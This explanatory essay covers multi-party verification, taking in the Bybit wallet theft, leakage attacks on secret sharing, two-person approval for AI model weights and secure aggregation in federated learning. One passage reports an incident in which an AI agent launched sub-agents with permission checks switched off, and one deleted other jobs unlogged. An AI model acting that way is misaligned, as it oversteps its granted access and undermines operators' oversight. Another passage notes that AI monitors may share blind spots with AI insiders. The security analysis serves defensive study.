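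On 21 February 2025 Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they signed actually gave attackers control of the program that held the money. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korean activity it calls TraderTraitor. An earlier advisory from the FBI and two other US agencies, *TraderTraitor* (2022), lists Lazarus Group and APT38 as other names for the hackers behind that activity, so the FBI holds the same hackers responsible for Ronin and Bybit.

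The break-in had happened at Safe 17 days earlier, on 4 February, when one of its developers downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator and the attackers took over the developer's laptop. The developer was one of very few staff with higher access, according to Safe's account, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers hijacked the developer's logged-in sessions on Safe's cloud servers, which got them past the second login check, and then altered the website. It still worked normally for other customers, but it showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected while sending a different transaction to their signing devices. The malicious code disappeared two minutes after the theft, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

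Most of the system worked as intended. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet program. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that the forensic firm Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. The authorized signers used their own keys, and all the signatures were valid.

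Three signatures were supposed to mean that three people had checked the transaction, but all three had checked it on the same website. Bybit therefore had only one source for what the transaction would do. Requiring three signers added no protection against an error in that source, and neither would requiring more signers who used the same website.

The signing devices could have provided a second source, because they receive the actual data to be signed. But they displayed it in a technical form that few people could read, and some models hardly displayed it at all. Rivas and colleagues found a visible difference in one field, which marked the transaction as a type that lets outside code act on the wallet. Even a careful signer might have accepted that, since Bybit had deliberately signed a similar transaction in January. Rivas and colleagues concluded that the signers had approved the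 data without examining it closely, and that designers should expect people to do this.

Safe's servers also failed to detect a sign of the attack. After each signature, the altered website restored the original request, so the signature no longer matched the request sent with it, but the server passed both on to the next signer. Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches, which is a sensible fail-secure rule. It might not have prevented the Bybit theft, though, because attackers who controlled the website could have left the fraudulent request in place and changed only what the signers saw.

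### Giving signers something else to check

Rivas and colleagues recommended a simpler wallet program, limited to the transfers Bybit needed. A signing device could then show the amount and the recipient in plain language, and nobody could sign away control of the wallet by mistake. Signers would need more time to compare the device's display with the request, and the exchange would have to give up unusual transactions or handle them another way.

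One reliable display is not enough if a thief can get the required approvals from other signers. In a 3-of-5 wallet, two signers may notice the fraud and refuse while the other three approve it. At least three of the five need a separate way of checking, unless those who notice can warn the rest in time. Buying all the displays from one supplier would again leave the signers without independent checks.

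Bybit could also have run its own service to compare each transaction with a list of permitted recipients and transaction types. The service might have detected the first signature and warned the other signers. It could not have blocked the theft by itself, because the wallet program accepted any transaction with three valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. Bybit could have made the check binding by requiring the service's signature too, but then nobody could have withdrawn anything while the service was down.

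Safe's repairs also interrupted service for customers who had nothing to do with Bybit. They had to wait while Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and brought the service back in phases.

### One bit from every share

A flaw common to all holders can do damage even if it never exposes a whole share. If five machines contain the same chip, a power measurement that reveals one bit of the share on one machine may work on all five. The usual count of compromised holders, f, would still be zero because no whole share has been exposed.

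The simplest scheme adds bit strings column by column without carrying, an operation called exclusive-or. Here is the four-bit secret 1011 split into three shares.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Share 1 | 0110 |
| Share 2 | 1100 |
| Share 3 | 0001 |
| Secret | 1011 |

Two whole shares reveal nothing, but the last bits of all three, 0, 0 and 1, show that the secret ends in 1.

Leaking one bit of a long random key does little harm, but leaks this small can reveal the entire secret in Shamir's scheme when it uses certain number systems of size 2^m. The smallest example has four numbers, 0 to 3. Addition is the exclusive-or of their two-bit forms, so 2 + 3 = 1 and any number plus itself is 0. Multiplication by 0 and 1 works as usual, and the other products are 2 · 2 = 3, 2 · 3 = 1 and 3 · 3 = 2.

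To split a secret s in a 2-of-3 scheme, the owner picks a random number a and gives holder i the share s + a · i. One complete share reveals nothing about s. But suppose the attacker learns one yes-or-no fact about each share: whether holder 1's is either 2 or 3, whether holder 2's is either 1 or 3, and whether holder 3's is either 1 or 2.

| Answers for holders 1, 2, 3 | Secret |
|---|---|
| no, no, no or yes, yes, yes | 0 |
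| no, yes, yes or yes, no, no | 1 |
| yes, no, yes or no, yes, no | 2 |
| yes, yes, no or no, no, yes | 3 |

If the secret is 2 and a is 1, the shares are 3, 0 and 1. The answers are yes, no and yes, which identify the secret as 2. The attack works because a either leaves all three answers unchanged or reverses all three, so the attacker can still tell which row they belong to.

Guruswami and Wootters proved the general result in *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes* in 2016. They were studying how a data storage operator who has lost one disk can rebuild its contents while fetching as little as possible from the others. Aoutouf and Augot (2026), in *On the Leakage of Massey Secret Sharing Schemes under Linear Computations*, state the theorem in terms of secret sharing. One bit from each share is enough to recover the secret when the number system has size 2^m, the secret and the shares together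 occupy every position in it, and the threshold k is at most half that size. With eight-bit numbers, that means 255 holders and a threshold of up to 128. At a threshold of 128, 127 complete shares (1,016 bits) reveal nothing, but 255 well-chosen bits, one from each holder, give the whole secret.

Arithmetic modulo a prime is much harder to attack. In exclusive-or arithmetic, two even numbers always have an even sum, but modulo 97, the even numbers 50 and 60 add up to 13, which is odd. Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved in 2018 that, for large groups and prime arithmetic, one bit of any kind from every share reveals almost nothing if k is at least 0.907n. They conjectured that the same holds when k is any fixed fraction of n.

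Later work lowered the fraction. Nguyen's proof, from October 2026, brought it below one half by only 10⁻¹⁴. Sun and Wootters independently got below one half in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026). A month later, Zhang, Wang and Kong reached 0.489 in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (2026). The conjecture is still open at one third, a threshold that many protocols for computing on shared data use.

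All these results are for large groups. Nguyen also proved that the scheme tolerates several leaked bits per share when k is above n/2, but for k = 3n/4 the formula allows two leaked bits per share only when n is at least 2¹⁹².

Known attacks limit how much leakage secret sharing can tolerate. Nielsen and Simkin showed in 2020 that one leaked bit per share is enough for an attack when the threshold k is around n/log n, and Hoffmann and Simkin extended the attack to noisy measurements. *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) describes an attack that works even at high thresholds, using about log₂ k bits per share plus a constant. It applies to Shamir's scheme and any other that restores the secret as a weighted sum of shares. If the threshold doubles, the attacker needs only about one more bit from each share, and making the shares longer does not prevent the attack.

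Keeping some shares where nobody can measure them helps more. In the 2-of-3 example, if holder 3 stores its share on paper in a safe, the attacker gets only two answers and is left with two candidate secrets instead of one. The attacker has still learned half the secret, and holder 3 has to open a safe before it can help restore the secret.

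## Two-person approval for access to model weights at AI companies

AI companies apply multi-source verification to their own staff by requiring a colleague's approval before an employee can access model weights. The best documented example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its system has the same potential weakness as Bybit's, because a second approval adds little if both people rely on the same information or answer to the same boss.

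### What a thief gains

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without these restrictions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the main reason for guarding weights, because the company is most concerned about people using a model over many exchanges to develop a biological or similar weapon. A thief could also train the model further so that it stops refusing such requests.

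A company can revoke stolen access to a model on its servers, but it can't stop a thief from using a copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a login credential for several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the contractors had access to that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If they had copied the weights, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the model.

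Stealing a public model's weights can also mean stealing a restricted model. Anthropic's Fable 5 is on general release, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Both have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind more filters, which would remain on Anthropic's servers if someone stole the weights.

Insiders matter because they already have some of the access that an outsider would have to break in to get. Even honest insiders can be a risk. At Ronin and Bybit, thieves took over the computer or account of an honest employee or developer and used that person's permissions.

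### One request, step by step

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens with two people's keys. The company, which sets out its safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published plans in October 2024 to apply this kind of control to model weights. The control was in place by May 2025, as one of more than 100 new security measures.

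Suppose an engineer has to inspect a damaged weights file.

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key, a small device that works only with the genuine login page. A stolen password is not enough.
2. The engineer enters a reason for the request.
3. A second person reads the request and approves or refuses it. The approval has to come at the time of the request, so nobody can collect approvals in advance.
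4. The system opens access for a limited period and then closes it automatically.
5. Security staff monitor access to the weights, using central logs and automatic alerts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists further checks around this process. Only company-approved devices can log in to systems containing weights. Employees with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject commands from outside approved networks, so a thief can't use stolen credentials from elsewhere.

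OpenAI described a similar process in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Access to storage that holds its weights requires several approvals and expires after a set time.

The process fails secure at steps 3 and 4. If no colleague answers, the engineer gets no access, and a permission expires even if everyone forgets about it. Automatic expiry would have helped at Ronin, where thieves got their fifth signature through a permission that nobody had withdrawn.

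Logging is different because work can continue when a log is missing. In an incident described on rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A fail-secure rule would have prevented any agent from starting on that cluster while logging was off.

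Neither the 2025 description nor the February 2026 list mentions emergency access. Many companies have a form of it, often called break-glass access, which lets one person in immediately and alerts everyone else. This helps an engineer who has to fix a failing system alone at night, but it also gives an attacker a reason to make a system fail. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, but it didn't name the controls. It withheld part of its February description of two-person approval for public safety reasons. In August it withheld caveats on six of its ten main controls and didn't identify the six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

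### How many people can approve

Two-person approval is a 2-of-n rule, where n is the number of people who can request or approve access. A larger n makes an approver easier to find but gives an attacker more people to target.

Suppose each eligible employee has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year and a 20% chance of being reachable at night, and that all these events are independent. Suppose also that the attacker can use any employees who are compromised.

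| Eligible employees | People needed, including the requester | Enough are compromised | Night request has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 39.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 2 | 8.9% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.43% | 13% |

With 50 eligible employees, requiring a third approver makes a successful attack about six times less likely. Keeping the two-person rule but cutting the group to ten makes it about 21 times less likely, though about one night request in eight would then have to wait until morning.

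Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a security programme begun in April had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time, without having to request it. In 2023 Anthropic had called for nobody to have standing access to critical systems, so the report suggests that the company had not fully met its own goal almost three years later.

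Two-person approval is harder to apply to automated accounts. A server that answers customers has to load the weights whenever it starts, and a company with thousands of servers can't ask two people to approve each start. An attacker who takes over the program that loads the weights may not need anyone's approval.

### Four ways around the second approver

Two-person approval works best against an attacker who controls one employee's account, because the attacker still needs another person to approve the request. But the second person may know little about the request beyond the reason on the screen, and an attacker can write a convincing reason. This was the problem at Bybit, where three signers checked a transaction on the same altered website. A phone call to the engineer named on the request would expose a hacker using that engineer's account, but to catch an engineer who is lying, the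 approver needs evidence that the engineer does not control, such as an error report from a machine the engineer says is damaged.

Two employees who work together can defeat a two-person rule by following it, with one requesting access and the other approving it. The log will show a normal request. Requiring a third person's approval would stop them but would add more delay.

An administrator of the approval system may be able to switch the rule off, as with any threshold that only software enforces. Anthropic has made this harder by requiring additional reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems and by requiring engineers to sign their changes cryptographically. An administrator who follows the normal process therefore needs a colleague to review the change. The remaining danger is that someone with enough control over the underlying cloud account could bypass both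 the review process and the approval system.

A senior executive without access to the weights can tell one subordinate to request it and another to approve the request. Both have reasons to obey, especially if the executive offers a plausible explanation. Because they share a boss, their two approvals protect against that boss no better than one would. An approver from outside the chain of command, such as someone the board appoints, would be more independent but would have to be available whenever engineers needed access.

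Encrypting the weights and splitting the key among employees would help against only one of the four. The comparison below uses a threshold of two in both designs.

| Who is compromised | Two-person approval in software | Stored weights under a 2-of-n split key |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | Stopped, unless the approver is deceived | Stopped, unless another holder is deceived |
| Two colluding employees | Not stopped | Not stopped |
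| Administrator of the approval system | Not stopped if the administrator can bypass the rule | Stopped |
| Senior executive | Not stopped if two subordinates obey | Not stopped if two holders obey |

A higher threshold would stop two colluders in either design, but only the split key protects against the administrator.

Even that protection ends when the model runs. Ordinary hardware needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, and whoever fully controls the machine can copy them from its memory. Methods that run a model on split weights avoid this but require much more computation. A company that serves customers day and night also can't call two holders every time a server restarts. If the company keeps the rebuilt key in a service that automatically gives it to servers, a single administrator of that service can again obtain the weights.

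A split key is most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and finished models that a company has decided not to release. Holders would need to meet only occasionally, so a threshold of three or four would cause little inconvenience.

### Slowing down the copy

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps weights, a defence that does not depend on approvals. In its announcement of the May 2025 measures, Anthropic explained that the size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to send an unusually large amount of data, which security staff can notice and block.

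The February 2026 risk report describes the weights as several terabytes in size. The following times are for a two-terabyte file and for a copy that a thief has shrunk to half a terabyte by storing each number less precisely.

| Outbound speed | Two terabytes | Shrunken copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second (a fast connection) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
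| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

The limit is useful only if someone notices the transfer in time. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the Ronin theft, and in that time a thief could finish sending the shrunken copy even at the lowest speed in the table. The total speed across all connections matters more than the speed of any one, since a thief who can use 100 connections at once would finish 100 times sooner.

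Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to lower them over time. By August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so engineers must permit each connection they need. They need quite a few because Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An employee who can approve these exceptions is another person a thief might want to compromise.

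Bandwidth limits can stop two colluding employees or an executive's subordinates from sending model weights out over the network, if none of them can change the limits. The limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals, as it prepared to build more of its own.

### Which insiders the policy covers

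Anthropic's weight-protection standard, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders and state attackers who target the company specifically. Insiders are classified by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access.

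Everyone who can use the two-person approval process is therefore a sophisticated insider, and protection against such insiders is outside the standard's scope. The process may still stop a dishonest engineer in practice, but Anthropic commits to protecting against a criminal who takes over the engineer's account, not against theft by the engineer.

Anthropic broadened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated the standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whereas the new text excluded any insider who was sophisticated or worked for a state.

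The definition also led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic met its own standard. The company's models run in data centres owned by other companies, some of which develop competing models. Critics argued that hundreds of people, including some employees of those companies, had the opportunity and a motive to get the weights. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage, so a reader would expect it to cover these people. The critics defined an insider as someone with authorised access to the weights, which a data-centre technician does not have.

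The opposing argument relied on the exact wording of the definition, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre operator has that access whether or not anyone has authorised it to read the weights. On this reading, the operator's staff are sophisticated insiders, so the standard excludes them and Anthropic has not broken it. Anthropic also requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against their own insiders.

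The wording favours the second reading, but that reading makes the promise much weaker. A cloud company's executives could direct the people who run the machines, and Anthropic's own approvers would never see a request. Requiring the partner to use two-person approval does not solve this, because the partner's approvers work for the same executives.

RAND, a US research organisation, takes a stricter approach to insiders. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

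| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses this scale to recommend how closely to guard models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's standard resembles level 3 in how it treats criminal groups, but not in how it treats insiders. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping weights on a few monitored systems and allowing fewer people to access the weights. Both measures make two-person approval more effective, because they reduce n and leave fewer machines on which someone could bypass it.

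Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers. The company said no leading AI developer could yet defend against such attackers. It also expected theft to become harder to prevent as it added computing sites with uneven security and as attackers gained better AI tools. Making it harder to misuse models through customer accounts could also make stealing the weights more attractive.

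thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that this level of protection was no longer adequate. By then, Anthropic had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself recommends that the industry prevent catastrophic risk from stolen weights even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's protections do not yet reach that goal.

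In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

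In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". An AI monitor can read far more records than people can, but if the insider is itself an AI agent, a monitor based on the same model might share its blind spots. The same concern would apply to approvals if engineers let some agents request access and others approve it, because two copies of one model would not be independent approvers.

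### Hardware that holds the weights

Two-person approval can control who receives the weights but not what that person does with them. Another possibility is specialised hardware that uses the weights without letting anyone read them.

Such a machine keeps the weights encrypted in storage and decrypts them only inside a secure enclave, like those proposed for election keys. A key store releases the decryption key only after the machine proves that its software is on an approved list. An administrator can restart or disconnect the machine but should not be able to copy the weights. Nevo and colleagues recommended this approach, known as confidential computing, to protect weights while a model runs.

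The security then depends heavily on the key store. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which presents a file format for encrypted weights, excludes attacks on the key store from its threat model. That is reasonable for research on file formats, but a company that adopts such a format still has to protect the store. Otherwise, a single administrator who can take the key and copy the encrypted files can still steal the weights.

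Splitting the key among several stores would remove this single point of failure. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, a machine would have to pass checks at three of the five stores before it could rebuild the key inside its enclave. The stores could run these checks automatically, so restarting a server wouldn't require a person. The stores would need separate administrators, and preferably different software, to avoid a repeat of the Ronin theft.

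The list of approved software needs the same protection. An attacker who can change the list can add a program that sends the weights out, and every store will then release its share to that program. The company could require several people to sign each change to the list. This is better than requiring human approval each time someone wants access to the weights, because software changes less often and several reviewers can examine the same program before it runs. However, an urgent repair would have to wait until enough reviewers had signed.

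If all the machines use the same chip, one flaw in it could expose the weights on any of them, no matter how many stores hold the key. Shared hardware would create the same weakness for election keys.

Physical isolation gives attackers fewer opportunities to exploit such flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. So far it has focused more on lost productivity than on the physical security that such sites would need.

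## Shares that protect model updates and watermark keys in federated training

In federated training, many devices or institutions, called clients, improve one model together while each keeps its own data instead of pooling it in one place. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it briefly on local data and returns an update, a list of numbers that describes how the weights should change. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

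A model update can reveal the data used to compute it, even when the data itself is never shared. For example, a simple model might multiply each input by a weight and add a constant. When it trains on one example, each weight changes in proportion to the model's error times the matching input, and the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. Dividing a weight's change by the constant's change therefore gives the input. If two weights change by 0.6 and 1.5 and the constant by 0.3, the inputs were 2 and 5. With a large neural network, the server can search for data that would have produced a similar update, according to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021).

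The server needs only the sum of the updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed a protocol that gives the server this sum and hides the individual updates. Their example was a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word, where a single update can reveal words the user has typed. Phones often lose their connection, so the protocol also had to work when some clients dropped out partway through.

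### Masks that cancel

Each client hides its update by adding random-looking numbers, called masks, which the server can remove only from the sum of the masked updates. The protocol has five steps.

1. Each client sends public keys to the server, which passes them on. Any two clients can then calculate the same secret number, called a seed, from one client's private key and the other's public key. A generator stretches the seed into a mask as long as the update.
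2. Each client draws another seed for a private mask. Using Shamir's scheme, it splits this seed among the clients, and it does the same with the private key behind its pairwise seeds. The server relays the shares in encrypted form and cannot read them.
3. Each client adds its private mask and its pairwise masks to its update and sends the result. In every pair, one client adds the shared mask and the other subtracts it.
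4. The server sends out a list of the clients whose masked updates have arrived, and each client signs the list it received.
5. Once a client has seen enough signatures on the same list, it sends the server one share for each client. For those on the list, this is a share of the private seed. For those that dropped out after step 2, it is a share of the private key. The server reconstructs these secrets and removes the remaining masks.

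Suppose clients A, B and C have the one-number updates 5, 8 and 11, and any two of them can restore a secret. The pairwise masks are 40 for A and B, 73 for A and C, and 26 for B and C. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count.

| Client | Update | Private mask | Pairwise masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 19 | + 40 + 73 | 37 |
| B | 8 | 62 | − 40 + 26 | 56 |
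| C | 11 | 55 | − 73 − 26 | 67 |

If all three numbers arrive, the pairwise masks cancel and the total is 60. The server reconstructs the private masks, which add up to 36, and subtracts them from 60 to get the correct sum, 24.

If C loses its connection after step 2, before it can send 67, the server has 37 + 56 = 93. A and B send their shares of both private seeds, so the server can subtract 19 and 62. The result, 12, still contains the masks 73 and 26, which C would have cancelled. A and B also send their shares of C's private key, which the server uses to recalculate the two masks. It subtracts their total of 99 and gets −87, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of 5 and 8.

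### Why the server may have only one kind of share

The private masks protect a client that the server has wrongly counted as missing. Suppose C was only slow, and its 67 arrives after the server has reconstructed C's pairwise masks. The server can add back 99 to get 66, which is C's update of 11 plus its private mask of 55. Without the private mask, 66 is consistent with any update. If the server could also collect two shares of C's private seed, it could compute the mask and learn the update. An honest client therefore never releases both kinds of share for the same client.

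A dishonest server can try to get around this by telling some clients that C is present and others that C is missing. Let t be the threshold, n the number of clients and f the number that collude with the server. To reconstruct both of C's secrets, the server needs t shares of each kind, or 2t in total. Each of the n − f honest clients gives it one share, and each colluding client gives it both. The server can therefore collect at most

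(n − f) + 2f = n + f

shares. It cannot reconstruct both secrets if

2t > n + f.

That protects any one client's pair of secrets, but by varying its lists the server could still learn the sum of a group smaller than t. For example, suppose there are five honest clients and t = 3, which satisfies the rule. The server tells clients 1 and 5 that 3 and 4 are missing, tells 2 and 4 that 3 and 5 are missing, and tells 3 that 4 and 5 are missing. Clients 3, 4 and 5 are each reported missing to at least three clients, so the server can reconstruct their private keys. Every client treats 1 and 2 as present, so the server also gets the private seeds of those two. It can then calculate the sum of the updates from clients 1 and 2.

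The signatures in step 4 prevent this through multi-source verification with a quorum of t. A client releases its shares only after seeing t signatures on the list it received. Honest clients sign one list each and the f colluding clients may sign two, so two different lists can both collect t signatures only if 2t ≤ n + f. The same inequality as before, 2t > n + f, therefore rules out conflicting lists.

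Every sum then covers at least t clients. Up to f of them may collude with the server and subtract their own updates, so the protocol guarantees only that at least t − f honest updates remain mixed together. In the example with C missing, A could help the server subtract A's update, 5, from 13 and learn B's update. With n = 3 and t = 2, the rule allows no colluding clients.

The rule also works only if the server cannot invent clients. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on a trusted registry of signing keys to prevent this. Without one, the server could pose as all the other clients in a victim's group and receive every share the victim handed out.

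### A higher threshold loses more rounds

A higher t protects against more colluding clients but requires more clients to stay until the end. If fewer than t remain, the server cannot remove the masks, and everyone's work in that round is wasted. The table is for 1,000 clients, and its last column assumes each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out.

| Threshold t | Colluding clients tolerated | Dropouts tolerated | Chance that the round fails |
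|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 | 499 | almost 0% |
| 551 | 101 | 449 | almost 0% |
| 667 | 333 | 333 | 1% |
| 720 | 439 | 280 | 91% |
| 800 | 599 | 200 | almost 100% |

According to *Armadillo* (2025), experiments on secure aggregation mostly assume that attackers control up to 10% of clients. A threshold of 551 protects against that many attackers and still tolerates 449 dropouts, so there is little reason to choose 720 under that assumption.

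Colluding clients can also cause a round to fail by staying silent at the end. If u other clients drop out, finishing the round requires n − u − f ≥ t. Together with the privacy rule, this gives

n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1.

Stored secrets needed only 2f + u + 1 holders. The extra clients are needed here because the server can falsely report which clients are missing. Far fewer are needed if the server follows the rules. In that case, the construction in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) can recover the sum as long as more clients stay than may be colluding.

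The protocol protects privacy but does not guarantee a correct sum. A dishonest client can double its real values or send bad shares, and Bonawitz and colleagues left both problems to future work. In 2017, proving that a single client's values were in the permitted range would have required more resources than the rest of the protocol. *Armadillo* added checks on clients' inputs, but it assumes the server follows the protocol.

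### From 2017 to phones in 2026

In 2017, the protocol roughly doubled the amount of data clients had to send. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, clients sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without protection. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million numbers, they sent 1.98 times as much.

Dropouts greatly increased the server's computing time. In a test with 1,000 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, it rose from 4.9 seconds with no dropouts to 181 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each missing client, the server had to recalculate the masks that client shared with every remaining client, which comes to 210,000 masks with 300 clients missing and 700 remaining. These times are for the simpler version of the protocol, without signatures.

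Later protocols reduced this work. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) describes LightSecAgg, in which the server reconstructs the sum of all masks in one step instead of handling each dropout separately.

In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) pointed out that phones may disconnect while a server waits for enough of them to join. If ten suitable phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes. In their protocol, each client sends a single encrypted message whenever it is ready and can then disconnect. The server adds up the messages without decrypting them, and a small committee helps it decrypt only the total. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 kilobytes.

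Privacy then requires most committee members to be honest. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested committees of 100. If the members are a random sample of all clients, the chance that at least half are dishonest is negligible when attackers control 10% of clients and about 3% when they control 40%. A dishonest member can also stop the server from getting any result.

If the server may be dishonest, additional helpers must check that it counts each client at most once. Otherwise, the server could count one client's number a thousand times and read it from the leading digits of the total. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work needed for this check.

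*DisAgg* (2026) applies secret sharing to the model updates themselves. Each client splits its whole update into shares and sends them to a small committee of other clients. Adding shares of two secrets gives a share of their sum, so each committee member adds up its shares and sends the result to the server. The server combines these results and sees only the total. Bonawitz and colleagues had rejected this approach because every share is as long as the update and a large group would have to receive them. With a small committee, *DisAgg* was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol for 100,000 clients with updates of 100,000 numbers each.

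According to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), Google has used two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds. In 2025, Google Research also described systems that rely on secure enclaves to combine users' data, with the Gboard phone keyboard as the example in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* and the Pixel Recorder app as the example in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*.

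The system Google announced in May 2026 combines encrypted aggregation with an enclave. Each phone sends one encrypted message, committees of clients help decrypt the total, and the server's program runs inside the enclave. Individual contributions stay encrypted even if someone breaks into the enclave. Google plans to use the system to collect statistics on how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content, rather than to train a model.

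### When the sum gives the data away

Even when individual model updates stay hidden, their sum can expose one person's data. If only one client in a round typed a rare word, the part of the sum for that word is that client's contribution. The protocol in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore withholds any entry in the sum to which too few clients contributed.

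A server could also falsely report helpers as missing to collect more of their shares. If it reports too many, the honest helpers stop the round. This protects the clients' data, but a real outage of the same size also stops the round.

Clients can also add random noise to their updates to hide individual contributions. But if each adds only part of the noise the sum needs, the protection weakens whenever a client drops out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the remaining clients must then make sure there is still enough noise.

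Pasquini and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can bypass all these protections and isolate one client's update by sending clients different models. Many neural networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is zero or less. The server sends the target the real model and sends everyone else a version whose weights and constants keep these units at zero whatever the data. Small changes to the weights then don't change the output, so training produces an update of zero. The sum of all the updates therefore equals the target's update, even with a million clients.

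Raising the threshold t does not help, because all the clients are present, honest and in agreement about who took part. As in the Bybit theft, the cryptographic checks pass because the deception happens before they run. Pasquini and colleagues also described a less conspicuous attack that changes only a few of the model's weights. The target's update for those weights is non-zero only if its data has a particular property, such as containing a certain record.

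*Flamingo* (2023) describes a simple defence in which each client calculates a short fingerprint of the model it received and adds it to the seeds for its pairwise masks. If two clients have different models, their masks no longer cancel and the server gets a meaningless sum. This adds almost no overhead, but one damaged copy of the model can spoil the round for everyone. The defence also cannot detect a malicious model that the server sends to every client. Four years after the attack, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still listed it as a threat and recommended checking that clients had received the same model.

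### A medical study that needs every site

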